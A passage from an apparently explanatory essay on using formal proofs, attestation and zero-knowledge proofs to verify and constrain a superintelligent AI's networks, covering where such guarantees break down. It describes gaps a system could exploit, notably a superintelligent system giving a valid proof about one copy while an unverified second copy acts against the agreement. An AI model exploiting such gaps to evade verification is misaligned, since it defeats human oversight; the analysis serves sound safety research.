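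Rewriting looks most useful for decisions that people want to be simple anyway, such as who may approve a payment or when a machine must shut down. People would also need assurance that the system uses the new code. Even after a verified program takes over a decision, the network may still be able to make the same decision itself and act on it by some other route.

### Letting a stronger system find the proof

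A superintelligent system might prove things about a network that people and current tools cannot. Provers have improved quickly enough to make this plausible, and by 2026 they had proved conjectures that people had tried and failed to prove.

The size of the network alone need not make checking impossible. A checker that processed a million parameters a second would go through all 671 billion once in about eight days. Whether checking is feasible depends more on how many times the checker would have to go through them, and for how many separate cases.

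A short proof may also not exist. Famous conjectures usually attract attention because mathematicians suspect they are true for a reason, but a network might never produce a certain output only because billions of small effects happen to cancel. Every proof might then have to work through an enormous number of cases. Gross and colleagues found no short proof with a tight guarantee even for a network that finds the largest of four numbers. They were people using particular techniques, so a stronger prover might well do better, but the mathematical results don't show how much better.

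The property may be false. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in more than a third of the tasks it settled. Some benchmarks include false properties on purpose, so this fraction doesn't show how often such properties fail in practice, but networks commonly behave well on ordinary inputs and badly on unusual ones.

A stronger system could avoid both difficulties by designing a new network that is easy to verify, much as AI provers rewrote a decompressor before proving things about it. The evidence so far is that networks designed to be easier to verify are less accurate, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* raises a similar objection to limiting how sharply a transformer can respond to changes in its input. A superintelligent designer might avoid this loss of accuracy, but people would be relying on an ability that no system has yet shown.

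### Whether the proved code is the code that runs

Even if the proof succeeds, it is about a mathematical object in Lean, while the system that affects people is electrical activity in a data centre. Several steps connect the two, and each can make the system behave differently from the object in the proof.

Compilers for ordinary code may contain bugs, though verified compilers such as CompCert largely solve this for some languages. Errors can also enter when developers move a neural network between programs. They usually train it in one, export it to a standard format and run it in another. George and colleagues describe exporters that record only the operations in one sample run and so miss branches that the model would take on other inputs. Two programs may also pad the edges of an image differently. The versions still look like the same network, but a proof about one doesn't apply to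 the other.

Rounding is another problem, because most verification methods assume exact real numbers and computers don't compute with them exactly. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, because the nearest numbers the format can store are 8 apart. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

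Until 2026, the judges of VNN-COMP allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny margin. One tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for the inputs but acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

A proof can include the rounding, but this takes much more computing time. George and colleagues wrote an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic in Lean. One stage in the design of a small controller took about 1,212 seconds with it, some 80,000 times longer than the 0.015 seconds it took in ordinary software. Someone must still establish that the actual processor follows the model. George and colleagues leave their graphics-processor code outside the proofs and explicitly assume that it agrees with the Lean definitions.

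These problems are much smaller for the surrounding program. A gateway can use whole numbers and run on a simple processor without a graphics chip, which is another reason to prove guarantees about the gateway.

### Showing which program is running

Even a perfect chain from theorem to machine code would not show that a machine is running that code. Attestation is evidence from a computer about the software it has loaded. In a common design, a protected chip calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software as the machine starts and signs it with a secret key. People elsewhere compare this hash with the hash of the version they checked. Andric's certificates contain hashes of the model's files for a similar reason, but they show only which files somebody tested, not which ones a machine is using.

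Attestation requires people to trust that the chip's maker built it properly and that nobody has extracted the key. They also have to assume that the running program hasn't changed since start-up, because a signature made then doesn't rule out later changes. These would be large assumptions if a superintelligent system controlled the building that housed the chip.

Cryptography can reduce the dependence on hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a model's owner can convince others that an output came from a particular model without revealing its parameters. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system called zkGPT that does this for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The proof takes under 25 seconds to produce and is about 101 kilobytes in size. It covers a calculation in rounded arithmetic, and the method doesn't yet handle training or the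 generation of long texts.

GPT-2's largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, so if the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 671 billion would need at least three hours for each such calculation. That is too slow for everyday use, though people could ask for proofs about a random sample of outputs. These proofs would show that an output came from the agreed model, but people would still need a separate theorem about how that model behaves to show that it is safe.

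### Updates and other copies

A theorem about a network depends on its exact parameters, so even brief further training produces a network that the theorem doesn't cover. A new proof need not start from scratch. Gross and colleagues used the same proof strategies on all 151 of their models by repeating the calculations with each model's parameters. People could do the same after an update if it didn't change how the network works. If it did, the guarantee might become too weak to be useful, and they would have to refuse the update or accept it without a proof.

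A system's behavior can also change while its parameters stay the same, because it may keep notes, acquire tools or receive new instructions. A proof about every possible input covers these changes if its statement treats them as inputs, but a proof about inputs near a few examples almost certainly doesn't.

The hardest part of the problem is ruling out other copies. Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can show that the agreed program ran on a certain machine or produced a certain output, but they cannot show that no other version is running somewhere else. To check that, people would need to know where all the powerful computers are and what each of them is doing. A proved gateway around one copy does not restrain a second copy elsewhere, so a superintelligent system could supply a valid proof about the first while the second did whatever the agreement was meant to prevent.
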